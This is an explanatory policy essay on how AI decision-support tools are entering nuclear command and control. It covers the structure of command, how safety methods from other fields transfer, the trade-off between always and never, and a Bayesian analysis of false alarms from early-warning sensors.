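# Scrutiny of AI decision-support tools in nuclear command and control

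## Nuclear command and control, and where AI tools enter it

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons by a national leader through an established chain of command. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each needs a way for its leader to learn of an attack, take advice, decide, and reach the crews who would carry out an order. The weapons must always work when the leader orders their use and never otherwise, two requirements that can conflict. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American system for the Federation of American Scientists, calls them positive and negative control. Computers have been used in this work since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network first used large machines to turn radar returns into tracks.

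Older programs follow rules that engineers wrote, while newer machine-learning systems find patterns in data. The latest of these can also summarise intelligence, draft assessments and compare courses of action. Nuclear-armed states are bringing such tools into the work that surrounds a nuclear decision. Several of these states have promised that a human will make the decision itself, but that promise does not settle how to examine the tools that inform that human. The command-and-control systems these tools are entering are older, larger and less tidy than the image of a president with a briefcase suggests.

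### Authority, and the machinery that carries it

People often use NC2 (nuclear command and control) and NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) interchangeably. NC3 is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the leader's authority takes effect. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). A president who orders a strike is exercising NC2. The radio that carries the order, the codes that prove who gave it and the officer who checks them are all part of NC3.

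The distinction matters for AI because a tool can change either the equipment or the procedure for deciding. A new filter in a radar's signal processor changes only the equipment. A ranked list of options presented at a leader's conference needs hardly any new equipment, but it changes the procedure. An examiner would have to look at both the hardware and the leader's procedures to find both tools.

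NC3 has no clear boundary. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), cites an estimate of more than 200 across the American armed forces. Most of these also serve conventional missions, an overlap specialists call entanglement. A much larger set of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence systems feeds information into them, and nobody counts those as nuclear.

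### The five functions

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. (Shanahan lists them under NC2 and Saltini and colleagues under NC3, which suggests that even specialists use the terms loosely.) A decision aid is a tool that informs or advises a person who keeps the power to decide. It could be used in all five functions, though for quite different tasks.

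Force management covers assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces. Much of this work is record-keeping, and software already does some of it. Saltini and colleagues describe automated reporting systems that continuously track the forces' readiness, so nobody has to poll the units. A more advanced tool might predict which missiles will need repair next month. Hays suggests that after an attack, AI could combine satellite, radar and signals intelligence to estimate which submarines, silos and bombers had survived.

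Planning means preparing and revising options for using nuclear weapons. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, keeps a library of prepared options and adapts them as a crisis develops. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to generate, evaluate and re-rank strike options continuously as intelligence arrives. The president would still choose, but the tool would determine which options ranked highest, and in a short crisis few people will read the whole list.

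Situation monitoring is the broadest of the five. It covers collecting, assessing and circulating information about forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and events of interest anywhere in the world. This includes early warning, which is the detection and assessment of a possible missile attack, and the slower monitoring of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers. An AI tool might label a heat source, match a satellite detection to a radar track, or flag a change in routine a day before an analyst would have noticed it.

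In doctrine, "decision-making" refers only to the assessment, review and consultation that come before the leader's yes or no. Saltini and colleagues report that command centres already have software that lays out options and their consequences under tight deadlines. Hays imagines a tool more like a wargame run alongside the crisis, which would use databases and raw intelligence to estimate how an adversary might respond to each American move.

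Force direction means carrying out the decision to launch, to stop, or to disable or destroy weapons. The decision has already been made, so there is less to advise on. Software can compose the message, route it around jamming and check it for signs of forgery. An error here can still be terrible, but it would affect how the decision is transmitted, whereas a bad tool in the other four functions distorts the decision before it is made.

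### From a sensor to an order

Suppose Russia launches missiles from its silos during a crisis in Europe. Hays works through a first strike of this sort, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* sets out which command is responsible for what. Correll answered the questions in writing for his October 2025 hearing as nominee to lead STRATCOM. The two sources together give a fair idea of the sequence of events, though much of the detail is secret.

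The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System would probably detect the attack first, from the heat of the rocket motors. US Space Command manages the sensors. Ground radars, such as the one at Clear in Alaska, would pick up the missiles later in their flight. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, a network that combines the sensor feeds, would characterise the threat while other software calculated each incoming weapon's trajectory, probable point of impact and time to impact. Analysts would compare the tracks with existing intelligence. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, is responsible for aerospace warning. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor agree, although Hays thinks the infrared satellites alone might be enough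 to wake the president.

The alert goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a series of conferences begins over secure lines. Participants in the first conference assess the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of STRATCOM join a missile attack conference to confirm the details of the launch and decide how to respond. Each conference follows a script, partly for speed and partly so that nobody skips a check.

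The president alone may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the principal military adviser and the usual channel for orders to the commanders, but commands no forces. A military aide stays close to the president with the "football", a case that holds war plans, authentication codes and communications equipment. To give an order, the president proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and chooses either a prepared option or one that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has adapted to the crisis.

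The Pentagon's command center and STRATCOM then turn the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it by several routes at once. Navy E-6B aircraft trail long antennas whose very-low-frequency signals can reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they received in advance, and no one can act on it alone. Most of the weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with an authorized code. Commanders can recall bombers, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile in flight.

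All of this may have to fit into 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, or a few minutes if the missiles come from a nearby submarine. The United States is deliberately vague about whether the president would respond that fast. The president could launch on warning, ordering retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads explode, or could wait for the first explosions or even the end of the attack. Hays finds elements of each approach in American plans. The faster the intended response, the more a leader depends on what the screens show in the first few minutes.

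Russia, like the United States, has a vast command system that dates from the Cold War and gives one person the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's is simpler and younger, and Saltini and colleagues argue that it can take in new technology quickly because there is less old hardware to adapt. India has a two-tier authority, with a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council to support it. In Pakistan the prime minister heads a National Command Authority, and a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, runs nuclear affairs day to day. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which means a single failure or strike could do more damage. The British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", sealed instructions to submarine captains in case all communication with London is lost. An aid that suits one of these systems could be useless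 or dangerous in another. For example, a tool that saves three minutes matters a great deal to a state that plans to launch on warning, but hardly at all to a submarine captain acting on sealed instructions.

### Advice and automated launch

The Soviet system Perimeter, nicknamed "Dead Hand", illustrates the boundary between supporting a launch decision and making it. Moscow brought it into service in the mid-1980s because it feared an American strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation. As former Soviet officers described it after the Cold War, the leaders could switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the shock, light and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system tested whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If there were explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers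 in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had also considered a version that would launch without any officers involved.

That unbuilt version would have been fully automated, launching missiles on sensor readings alone. Perimeter, as the officers described it, left the last step to people, but it was more than a decision aid because automatic conditions determined who had the power to launch. A decision aid does not change who holds that power. One way to test a system is to imagine that its output appears on a screen and nobody responds. If no weapon moves and no authority changes hands, the system is a decision aid.

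Some real tools don't fit clearly on either side of this line. Early-warning software escalates an alert by itself once a reading passes a preset threshold, but it can only summon people. Message-composition software gives no advice and acts on a decision, but only after a human has made it. Passing the test is also little evidence that a tool is safe, because a tool that persuaded a president that an attack was under way would pass.

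### Four kinds of tool

"AI" covers programs that have little in common and need different kinds of scrutiny. The simplest is a classifier, which labels a signal, for example as a missile or sunlight, or as a warhead or a decoy. The Defense Support Program, the American early-warning satellites of the 1970s, relied on automatic recognition of infrared signatures to distinguish missile plumes from background clutter. Hays treats this as a forerunner of today's pattern recognition. More recently, the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. A classifier's answers are easy to check if someone knows what the signal actually was.

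A fusion system combines several sources into one picture, as the attack-assessment network in the sequence above does. Fusion is attractive mainly because it can correct a single bad sensor, but it also hides the sources from the person reading the result. A commander who sees one confident track on a map may not know whether it comes from three sensors or one. Anyone examining such a system would have to check both the labels and the weight each source received.

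A language model is a program that has learned from large bodies of text and can write text, including analysis and advice. An intelligence officer might ask one to summarize forty reports about a rival's missile exercise on a single page, which might then be used in a briefing. Shanahan considers this a more immediate risk than most people in the field think. He cites the spread of such models through US federal agencies, but no case inside nuclear command. The spread has been fast. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports nearly 2 million users for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. A written assessment is much harder to check than a label, because each sentence can be true while the page as a whole misleads.

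An agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal, choosing each step based on the result of the last. An agent told that a communications link has failed might query the network, try other routes and change the settings until messages flow again. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has been developing autonomous agents to defend critical military networks against cyberattack. Hays proposes this work as a model for keeping nuclear communications open under attack, but neither Hays nor Shanahan names an agent in use in a nuclear system. Examiners have to consider an agent's actions as well as its statements. Shanahan warns that enforcing limits on what an agent may do is far harder than directing it to a task.

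One product can be several of these at once. A fusion system may contain a dozen classifiers, and an agent may use a language model to decide what to do next. An outsider therefore learns very little about a tool when a government describes it as "decision support".

### The public record of adoption

American officials have become steadily more open about wanting AI, and a little more open about already having it. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". He went further in his written statement to the Senate in March 2025, saying that STRATCOM would use AI to speed up human decision-making and that he saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Saltini and colleagues note that this was the first of the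 annual statements to include a section on NC3 and AI. In March 2026 Cotton's successor, Admiral Correll, told the House of Representatives that "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

Between the last two statements, in September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. That is hard to reconcile with what Cotton had written six months earlier about adopting AI into the nuclear systems architecture, which expressed an intention, however vague. Shanahan may well have been right about what is actually in service, and Correll's use of "integral" does not contradict this. STRATCOM has six assigned responsibilities, including global strike and operations in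 the electromagnetic spectrum, and Correll tied the word to the analysis of "vast data streams". That description would fit either intelligence analysis at headquarters or software inside the warning system. Shanahan also thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter the systems next to NC3, and entanglement blurs the boundary between those systems and NC3 itself.

Later evidence points to a gap between ambition and delivery. In June 2026 the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, according to an opinion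 article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). In August Correll told an intelligence conference in Tampa that AI could supply decision-support tools and wargaming systems at the strategic level, but that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" on integrating and deploying new technologies, according to GovCIO Media. Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, Stratcom chief says* (2026) also covered the speech. A commander asking for more has reason to stress what is missing, but his remark fits Scharre and Depp's judgement better than the idea that nuclear command already runs on machine learning.

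Saltini and colleagues reached a bolder conclusion in July 2025, that the integration of cutting-edge AI was "highly likely" to be under way already. They acknowledge that much of NC3 is classified and that they "connected the dots" from open sources. Some of their inferences are weakly supported. One draws on the work of OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, with US national laboratories, where researchers have tested language models on nuclear questions. Those laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the command system, so a trial at Los Alamos is weak evidence that STRATCOM is adopting such models. Another concerns a naval data link that Saltini and colleagues expect to gain AI in its next version, although BAE Systems, the company that develops it, does not mention AI. There is much stronger evidence for the older automation on their list, such as readiness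 reporting and the fusion of warning data, but little of it needs machine learning.

There is even less public evidence about the other nuclear powers. China joined the United States in November 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Russia reported a similar policy to a treaty conference in May 2026. Neither statement identifies any tool in use. Britain and France promised human control over every action critical to a nuclear decision in a 2022 joint paper with the United States. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI.

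## What sets nuclear command apart from other safety-critical work

Engineers and regulators already examine software in aircraft, power stations and hospitals that can kill people if it goes wrong. Their methods are the obvious starting point for examining a decision aid for nuclear command. Specialists disagree about how much can be borrowed, which depends on how closely nuclear command resembles those fields.

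### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between positive and negative control the "always/never dilemma", since the weapons must always work on the leader's order and never without it. Scott Sagan used the phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), after searching formerly classified archives and finding a history of close calls with American weapons. In a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concluded that the military had been "asked to do the impossible". Political leaders wanted forces that could destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice on any day of the year, even after a catastrophic nuclear attack on the United States. They also wanted there never to be a serious accident, an accidental detonation or unauthorised use. Sagan thought the commands had done better than anyone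 should have expected, although their record was worse than people knew at the time.

The clearest case of one half harming the other is pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers (2017) trace the American practice to an authorisation that President Eisenhower gave in 1957. Between his administration and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority. Pre-delegation serves the "always" half well because an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting his communications. It also costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that could withstand every conceivable attack.

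A commander who may have to act alone needs everything that goes into a valid launch order, and the weapons cannot have an electronic lock that only Washington can open. That commander could then issue an unauthorised order, and the crews further down would have no way to tell. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack he would destroy them before they took off, though a president might have preferred to wait. By 1968 a plan called Project Furtherance provided, in some circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond to one country without striking the other, and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. The United States reportedly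 planned to revoke at least some of these powers in 1976, but whether any remain is secret.

Measures that serve "never" have the opposite drawback. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber operations and nuclear weapons* points out that weapons kept apart from the command network under layers of safeguards are more likely to be destroyed or disabled in a crisis. A safeguard can even defeat its own purpose. Sagan argues in a conference abstract, also titled *Limits of safety*, that extra safety devices in a highly complex organisation often produce hidden common-cause failures, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together.

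The same dilemma applies to decision aids. If engineers tune a warning tool to miss no real attacks, it will raise more false alarms. An access check that keeps intruders out of a planning tool may also lock out a tired officer who mistypes a code with ten minutes left.

### Five fields compared

The table below compares nuclear command, mainly in the United States, with four other fields where work can be dangerous and urgent. It covers seven points that affect how people examine AI decision-support tools.

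| | Nuclear command | Civil reactor | Airliner | Intensive care | Conventional air defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Disputed; depends on whether forces can survive an attack | Shut down and keep cooling | Fly by hand, divert, land | Care by hand; no "off" | Hold fire, at the risk of a hit |
| Can people undo an error? | Until launch | Often, until the core is damaged | Often, until a crash | Sometimes | Mostly only before firing |
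| Operating experience | Decades of watching, no nuclear exchange | Roughly 20,000 reactor-years | Tens of millions of flights a year | Millions of patients a year | Exercises and some combat |
| Intelligent opponent | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Hardly ever | Yes |
| Time to decide | Minutes to weeks | Seconds to days | Seconds to hours | Seconds to days | Seconds to minutes |
| Who can stop the decision | Many can stop a false alarm; nobody has a formal veto over the president | Licensed operators and automatic trips | Either pilot | Several clinicians | Crew and commander |
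| Outside inspection | Very little | Extensive | Extensive, with published accident reports | Fairly extensive | Little |

Even in civil fields, switching a system off is rarely enough to make it safe. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling and three cores melted. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, though its crew can usually disconnect a faulty autopilot and land somewhere else. A patient on a ventilator still needs air when the machine is turned off, but a nurse can supply it by squeezing a bag. The safe default in these fields is usually a cruder procedure that people can keep up for a while, and nuclear command may have such a procedure too.

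### Whether methods from other fields carry over

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, advises Congress and the executive branch not to assume that generic methods of checking AI will work in nuclear settings. According to the report, the thresholds for reliability, auditability and resistance to attack are likely to be much higher there.

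A more sweeping argument would be that safety engineering methods from other fields do not carry over to nuclear command at all, because they rely on conditions it lacks. Those conditions are a safe state to fall back on, errors that people can correct, a long operating record, faults that arise by chance, several people who can intervene in time, and outside inspectors. Each premise is partly true, but some are much stronger than others.

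Operators who distrust a reactor can default to safety by shutting it down, but a state that switches off its early-warning radars may invite the attack it fears. Even an accidental gap in coverage is alarming, because officers have to work out whether a sensor has broken down or a war has started. In 2018 the United States threatened to consider nuclear use in response to even non-nuclear attacks on its warning or command systems. A commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2018) calls this a marked departure, since its author knew of no earlier explicit threat of the kind.

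Nobody can safely stop watching for an attack, but a leader may still be able to wait before acting on what the sensors report, because submarines hidden at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate later. *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (Davis, 2019) argues that after a surprise nuclear attack the United States could reasonably delay its response for many hours to deliberate. Davis, a former senior Pentagon official, would keep launch on warning, which he calls launch under attack, only as an option during extreme alert, and not as the default even then. He takes this position although he opposes further cuts in American strategic weapons and supports modernising them. He also reports that most strategists deplore a launch-on-warning posture but want to keep the technical ability to do it.

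Waiting works only if the leader or a legitimate successor survives and can still reach the submarines. Davis recalls that the most credible assessments of the mid-1980s predicted massive retaliation even after a Soviet first strike. Yet there was always a worry that in an extreme crisis military advisers would press the president to launch at once, since nobody could be certain the command system would still work after an attack. Land-based missiles add to the pressure because an attacker could destroy them in their silos. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, observes that scrapping them would obviously reduce the risk from mistaken warnings, though he takes no position on whether to do it.

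Some nuclear states have a safe default, but it depends on their forces and may not last. Not every nuclear state has submarines that can hide, and Shanahan and Lin both warn that AI combined with better sensors might let an adversary find submarines at sea. Two states could use the same warning tool and face very different risks, which is why Lin insists on judging AI in nuclear command together with a country's weapons, doctrine and command arrangements.

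The aid is easier to switch off than the warning system around it. For Lin, one sign of a lower-risk use of AI is separability, which means that people and systems can carry on competently if the AI fails or is unavailable. If a new AI filter on a radar malfunctions, the operators can go back to the older signal processing, much as a pilot disconnects an autopilot. This works only if somebody maintains the older processing and the crews still practise with it.

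Nuclear command differs from other safety-critical work in the scale of a possible disaster and in what happens afterwards. A launched missile cannot be recalled, but a plane crash or a death in intensive care is just as final for the people who die. In nuclear command, as in a cockpit, people can correct many mistakes before the point of no return, including a wrong label or a mistaken assessment. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied wrecks and manufacturers changed their designs, but after a nuclear war there might be nobody left to investigate.

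The lack of operating experience is therefore a more serious obstacle. The United States has watched for missile attacks for more than 60 years but has never fought a nuclear war with the system. Shanahan says no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who wrote a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, notes, however, that American missile warning is already highly automated and that engineers can draw on data from earlier launches. They can thus build up a track record for a classifier that labels missile plumes, but not for the full chain from sensor to president.

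Civil reactor engineers faced a milder form of this problem, because severe accidents were too rare for them to estimate the frequency by counting. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think the engineers' solution can be adapted to nuclear command. That solution, the event tree, goes back to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. An analyst starts with a fault, lists the safeguards that might catch it and estimates how often each would fail. Saltini and Pan's example starts with an AI system that reports a threat which does not exist, an error known as confabulation or hallucination. Redundant systems may correct the data. If they don't, operators may check it against the original early-warning readings. If both safeguards fail, people draw up strike recommendations based on the false threat.

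The analyst multiplies the probabilities along the branch where every safeguard fails, does the same for other possible faults, and compares the total risk with a numerical limit like those reactor regulators use. If the risk is too high, the state removes an AI component or strengthens a safeguard. Saltini and Pan prefer this to a simple promise of human control, which does not show how often the human would catch the error and which they think creates a false sense of security.

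Multiplying the failure rates is the weak point, because the failures may not be independent. Suppose the redundant systems miss one false threat in a hundred, and so do the operators. If the failures are independent, one false threat in ten thousand gets through. If both depend on the same corrupted feed, the operators will almost certainly miss what the systems miss, and the true figure may be close to one in a hundred. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the technique copes poorly with human and organisational causes, that American regulators still require layered safeguards, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. Drawing the tree could still be worthwhile, because it may reveal a shared feed even when nobody can fill in the numbers.

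Some researchers hoped that good organisation could make up for missing experience. They studied groups that do hazardous work with few accidents, such as aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic controllers, and called them high-reliability organisations. If these groups' habits explain their safety, a nuclear command could copy those habits. Sagan was sceptical, arguing that one failure quickly causes others in a tightly coupled system and that people with parochial interests learn too little from near-accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also consider the high-reliability findings of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A nuclear command can adopt a carrier crew's training and discipline, but it would be hard to show that these had made it as safe.

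Civil safety methods have the most difficulty with an intelligent opponent. An attacker may wait to strike until a backup system is under repair, whereas a reactor pump's failure is not deliberately timed. The attacker could also plant false data and jam the sensor that would have exposed it, so the frequencies in an event tree would be of little use. Power stations and airlines plan for sabotage, but their reliability figures mostly reflect failures caused by wear, weather and human error.

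Like nuclear command, conventional air defence faces an opponent and leaves little time to decide. Its crews expect jamming and decoys, and they train against people who play the enemy. Those methods should transfer well to nuclear command, as should the lessons from air defence's failures. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's system had tracked the aircraft climbing, while some of the crew reported that it was descending. The US Navy could investigate the disaster and retrain its crews, which might not be possible after a mistaken nuclear launch.

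Decision times in nuclear command are not always short. Shanahan notes that leaders may have minutes in a launch-on-warning scenario but days or weeks in others. It is harder to dispute that few people can stop a decision, at least in the United States. Either pilot of an airliner can call off a landing, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), only the president has the authority to give or rescind a launch order. Davis quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying that the system is "not designed to debate the decision".

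Analysts and duty officers can stop a false alarm before it reaches the president, but no one has a formal veto over a president's order to use nuclear weapons. In President Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military not to act on White House orders unless he or Henry Kissinger had cleared them. Schlesinger gave a different account in a later interview, and Davis suspects that he was being careful about the limits of his authority. Either way, the check would have been improvised. Davis would instead require the president to get an independent authority's assent before using nuclear weapons first.

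The last premise, secrecy, limits who can inspect a system but does not make inspection impossible. A government can give outside specialists security clearances, and Davis wants independent experts to help judge whether the command system would still work under every plausible threat. The public would learn less from such a review than it does from an air crash investigation.

The sweeping argument therefore fails, but the roundtable's more cautious warning still holds. Examiners can borrow event trees from reactor engineers, opposing teams from air defence, and manual fallbacks from aviation and medicine, but not the long record of successes and failures that gives people in the civil fields reason to trust the results.

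### What a decision aid has to do

According to Shanahan, American doctrine requires nuclear command and control to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring. A decision aid that people rely on in a crisis has to meet much the same standard. It must be available at any hour, because an attack could come without warning. Its output must arrive while it can still affect the decision. It must be secure, because an opponent has a strong reason to alter its data. It must also survive an attack, perhaps in a reduced form aboard an aircraft that has lost contact with every data centre.

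The comparison with other fields adds three more demands, one of which is traceable reasoning. When a single person makes an irreversible decision and few outsiders have inspected the tools, the staff must be able to trace a conclusion back to the readings and assumptions behind it. Machine learning makes this difficult. Lin explains that a trained model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot translate into comprehensible rules. A model also finds correlations, which do not explain why something is happening. Developers can still record which sources and model version produced an output. This record falls well short of an explanation, but it would let an officer notice that three reports came from one sensor.

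It matters that a nuclear decision aid shows its uncertainty, because there is no wartime record of how often such aids are wrong. A leader who sees only a best estimate cannot tell what would change it. Davis thinks better aids would show how much their results depend on assumptions, including how certain it is that a massive attack is imminent or under way.

The aid must also keep waiting available as an option for the leader. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels takes time and encourages restraint. The roundtable report treats the option of restraint as a policy objective in its own right. An aid that ranks six strike options but omits delay narrows the leader's choices. It would be more useful if it also showed what the leader might learn in the next hour and what forces the country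 might lose by waiting.

Long's paper for the roundtable shows how these demands conflict by describing a series of tools. American presidents already have a decision aid, a binder of reference material called the Nuclear Decision Handbook or "Black Book". Long imagines the same information on a tablet, then in three-dimensional displays, then with links to other databases. A later version would offer information that the president seemed to want but did not know how to request, and the last would recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. Long considers each step potentially reasonable, but probably riskier than the one before.

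The binder needs no electricity, no foreign hacker can change it, and its authors can account for every page. But it goes out of date, and the president cannot ask it questions. A tablet is quicker to search but easier to attack. A tool that predicts what the president wants to know might save more time, but the staff could struggle to explain why it displayed one fact and left out another.

Availability and security conflict in the same way as "always" and "never", since every password or integrity check can lock out a legitimate user. Survival conflicts with both security and traceability. Extra copies of a tool make it harder to destroy but give intruders more places to break in, and identical copies share the same faults. A copy that has lost its communication links may also have to work with old data that nobody can check against the source.

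Timeliness conflicts with traceable reasoning and visible uncertainty because people need time to read sources and ranges, and a commander in a hurry will want a one-line summary. Some defenders of deterrence might add that a display that shows a lot of uncertainty could paralyse a president during a real attack. That is a risk, but hiding the uncertainty would not make the evidence stronger.

In principle, a faster tool can give a leader more time to wait and think before deciding. An assessment that takes two minutes instead of six frees four minutes. The leader loses that time if the organisation shortens its schedule to match the tool, and the roundtable report warns that faster systems can make institutions more brittle if they reduce the time for judgement, communication and correction.

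Davis wants the United States to put more weight on control and avoiding accidents and ill-informed use than it did in the Cold War. A state that trusts its submarines to survive a first strike can do so and accept a slower decision aid that explains its output. A state that expects to lose its forces in a first strike will be tempted to put speed and availability first, and its leader would then have the least chance of catching the aid's mistakes.

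## Warning of attack: false alarms, base rates and independent confirmation

A warning tool can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one in time (a missed attack). A false alarm could lead a country to start a war because it wrongly believes it is under attack, while a missed attack could leave it without the forces or the leader it needs to respond.

Engineers can usually reduce missed attacks by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. For example, software might score each flash of heat a satellite detects from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles a rocket plume, and raise an alarm at 80 or above. A missile rising through thick cloud might score 75 and a burning gas well 85. Lowering the threshold to 70 would catch the missile but also set off alarms for many more fires. If the threshold were 90, the software would ignore the gas well but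 miss more missiles. A better sensor or classifier separates the scores of missiles and fires more clearly, which can reduce both kinds of error. As long as the scores overlap, though, someone has to decide where to set the threshold.

The American warning system has long favoured sensitivity. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained that it had to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections, a balance they called "a continuing problem".

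Missed attacks are harder to count than false alarms because there has been no missile attack to detect, so test launches are the best substitute. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, describes a chain of radio transmitters and receivers on either side of the Soviet Union and China that picked up the disturbance a rising missile makes in the upper atmosphere. In 1966 and 1967, the chain detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, or about 94%. That rate was measured on real missiles, but it might not hold in an attack, which could come from other launch sites or involve many missiles at once.

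### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a tool that detects 99% of attacks has just raised an alarm. It is tempting to conclude that an attack is 99% likely. That confuses the chance of an alarm given an attack with the chance of an attack given an alarm, and the two can differ enormously. The missing ingredient is the base rate, or prior, which is how probable an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule puts the pieces together:

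P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term covers every alarm, true or false:

P(alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)

In words, the chance that an alarm is real is the share of all alarms that real attacks cause.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack in a given period is 1 in 1,000,000, the tool detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm in 1 period in 10,000. If each period lasted an hour, there would be a false alarm about every 14 months and an attack about every 114 years. Over 100 million periods, the tool would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. About 1% of alarms would therefore be real. The table repeats this count for 100 million periods under other conditions.

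| Invented case | Real attacks with this reading | False readings | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| The same, with ten times fewer false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | about 9% |
| Two fully independent sensors of the original quality agree | 98 | 1 | about 99% |
| Two sensors agree, but 1 false alarm in 100 has a cause common to both | 98 | 101 | about 49% |
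| One sensor raises an alarm in a crisis (prior of 1 in 1,000) | 99,000 | 9,990 | about 91% |
| One sensor raises an alarm and an independent one stays silent | 1 | 9,999 | about 0.01% |
| The same disagreement in a crisis | 990 | 9,989 | about 9% |

Even if engineers managed the difficult task of cutting false alarms by a factor of ten, ten alarms in eleven would still be false. Adding a second sensor no better than the first, and requiring both to agree, would reduce false alarms far more, because both sensors would have to give a false alarm in the same period by coincidence. This rule would miss about 2 attacks in 100, compared with 1 in 100 for a single sensor.

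Almost all of the gain from a second sensor depends on the two sensors' errors being independent. If 1 false alarm in 100 has a shared cause, such as a cable or software that serves both sensors, then the chance that an attack is real when both sensors report it is little better than even. Years of testing each sensor separately could miss this problem, because each sensor's own error rate stays the same.

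An alarm that would probably be false in quiet times is probably real in a crisis, even from the same sensor, because an attack is more likely when two states are close to war. But the prior is a judgement, and there is no record of past nuclear attacks to check it against. If one analyst puts the prior chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the first should conclude that the alarm is 91% likely to be real and the second 9%. The last row of the table may be the most worrying for a leader, because a silent second sensor almost rules out an attack in quiet times but leaves a chance of roughly one in eleven in the crisis.

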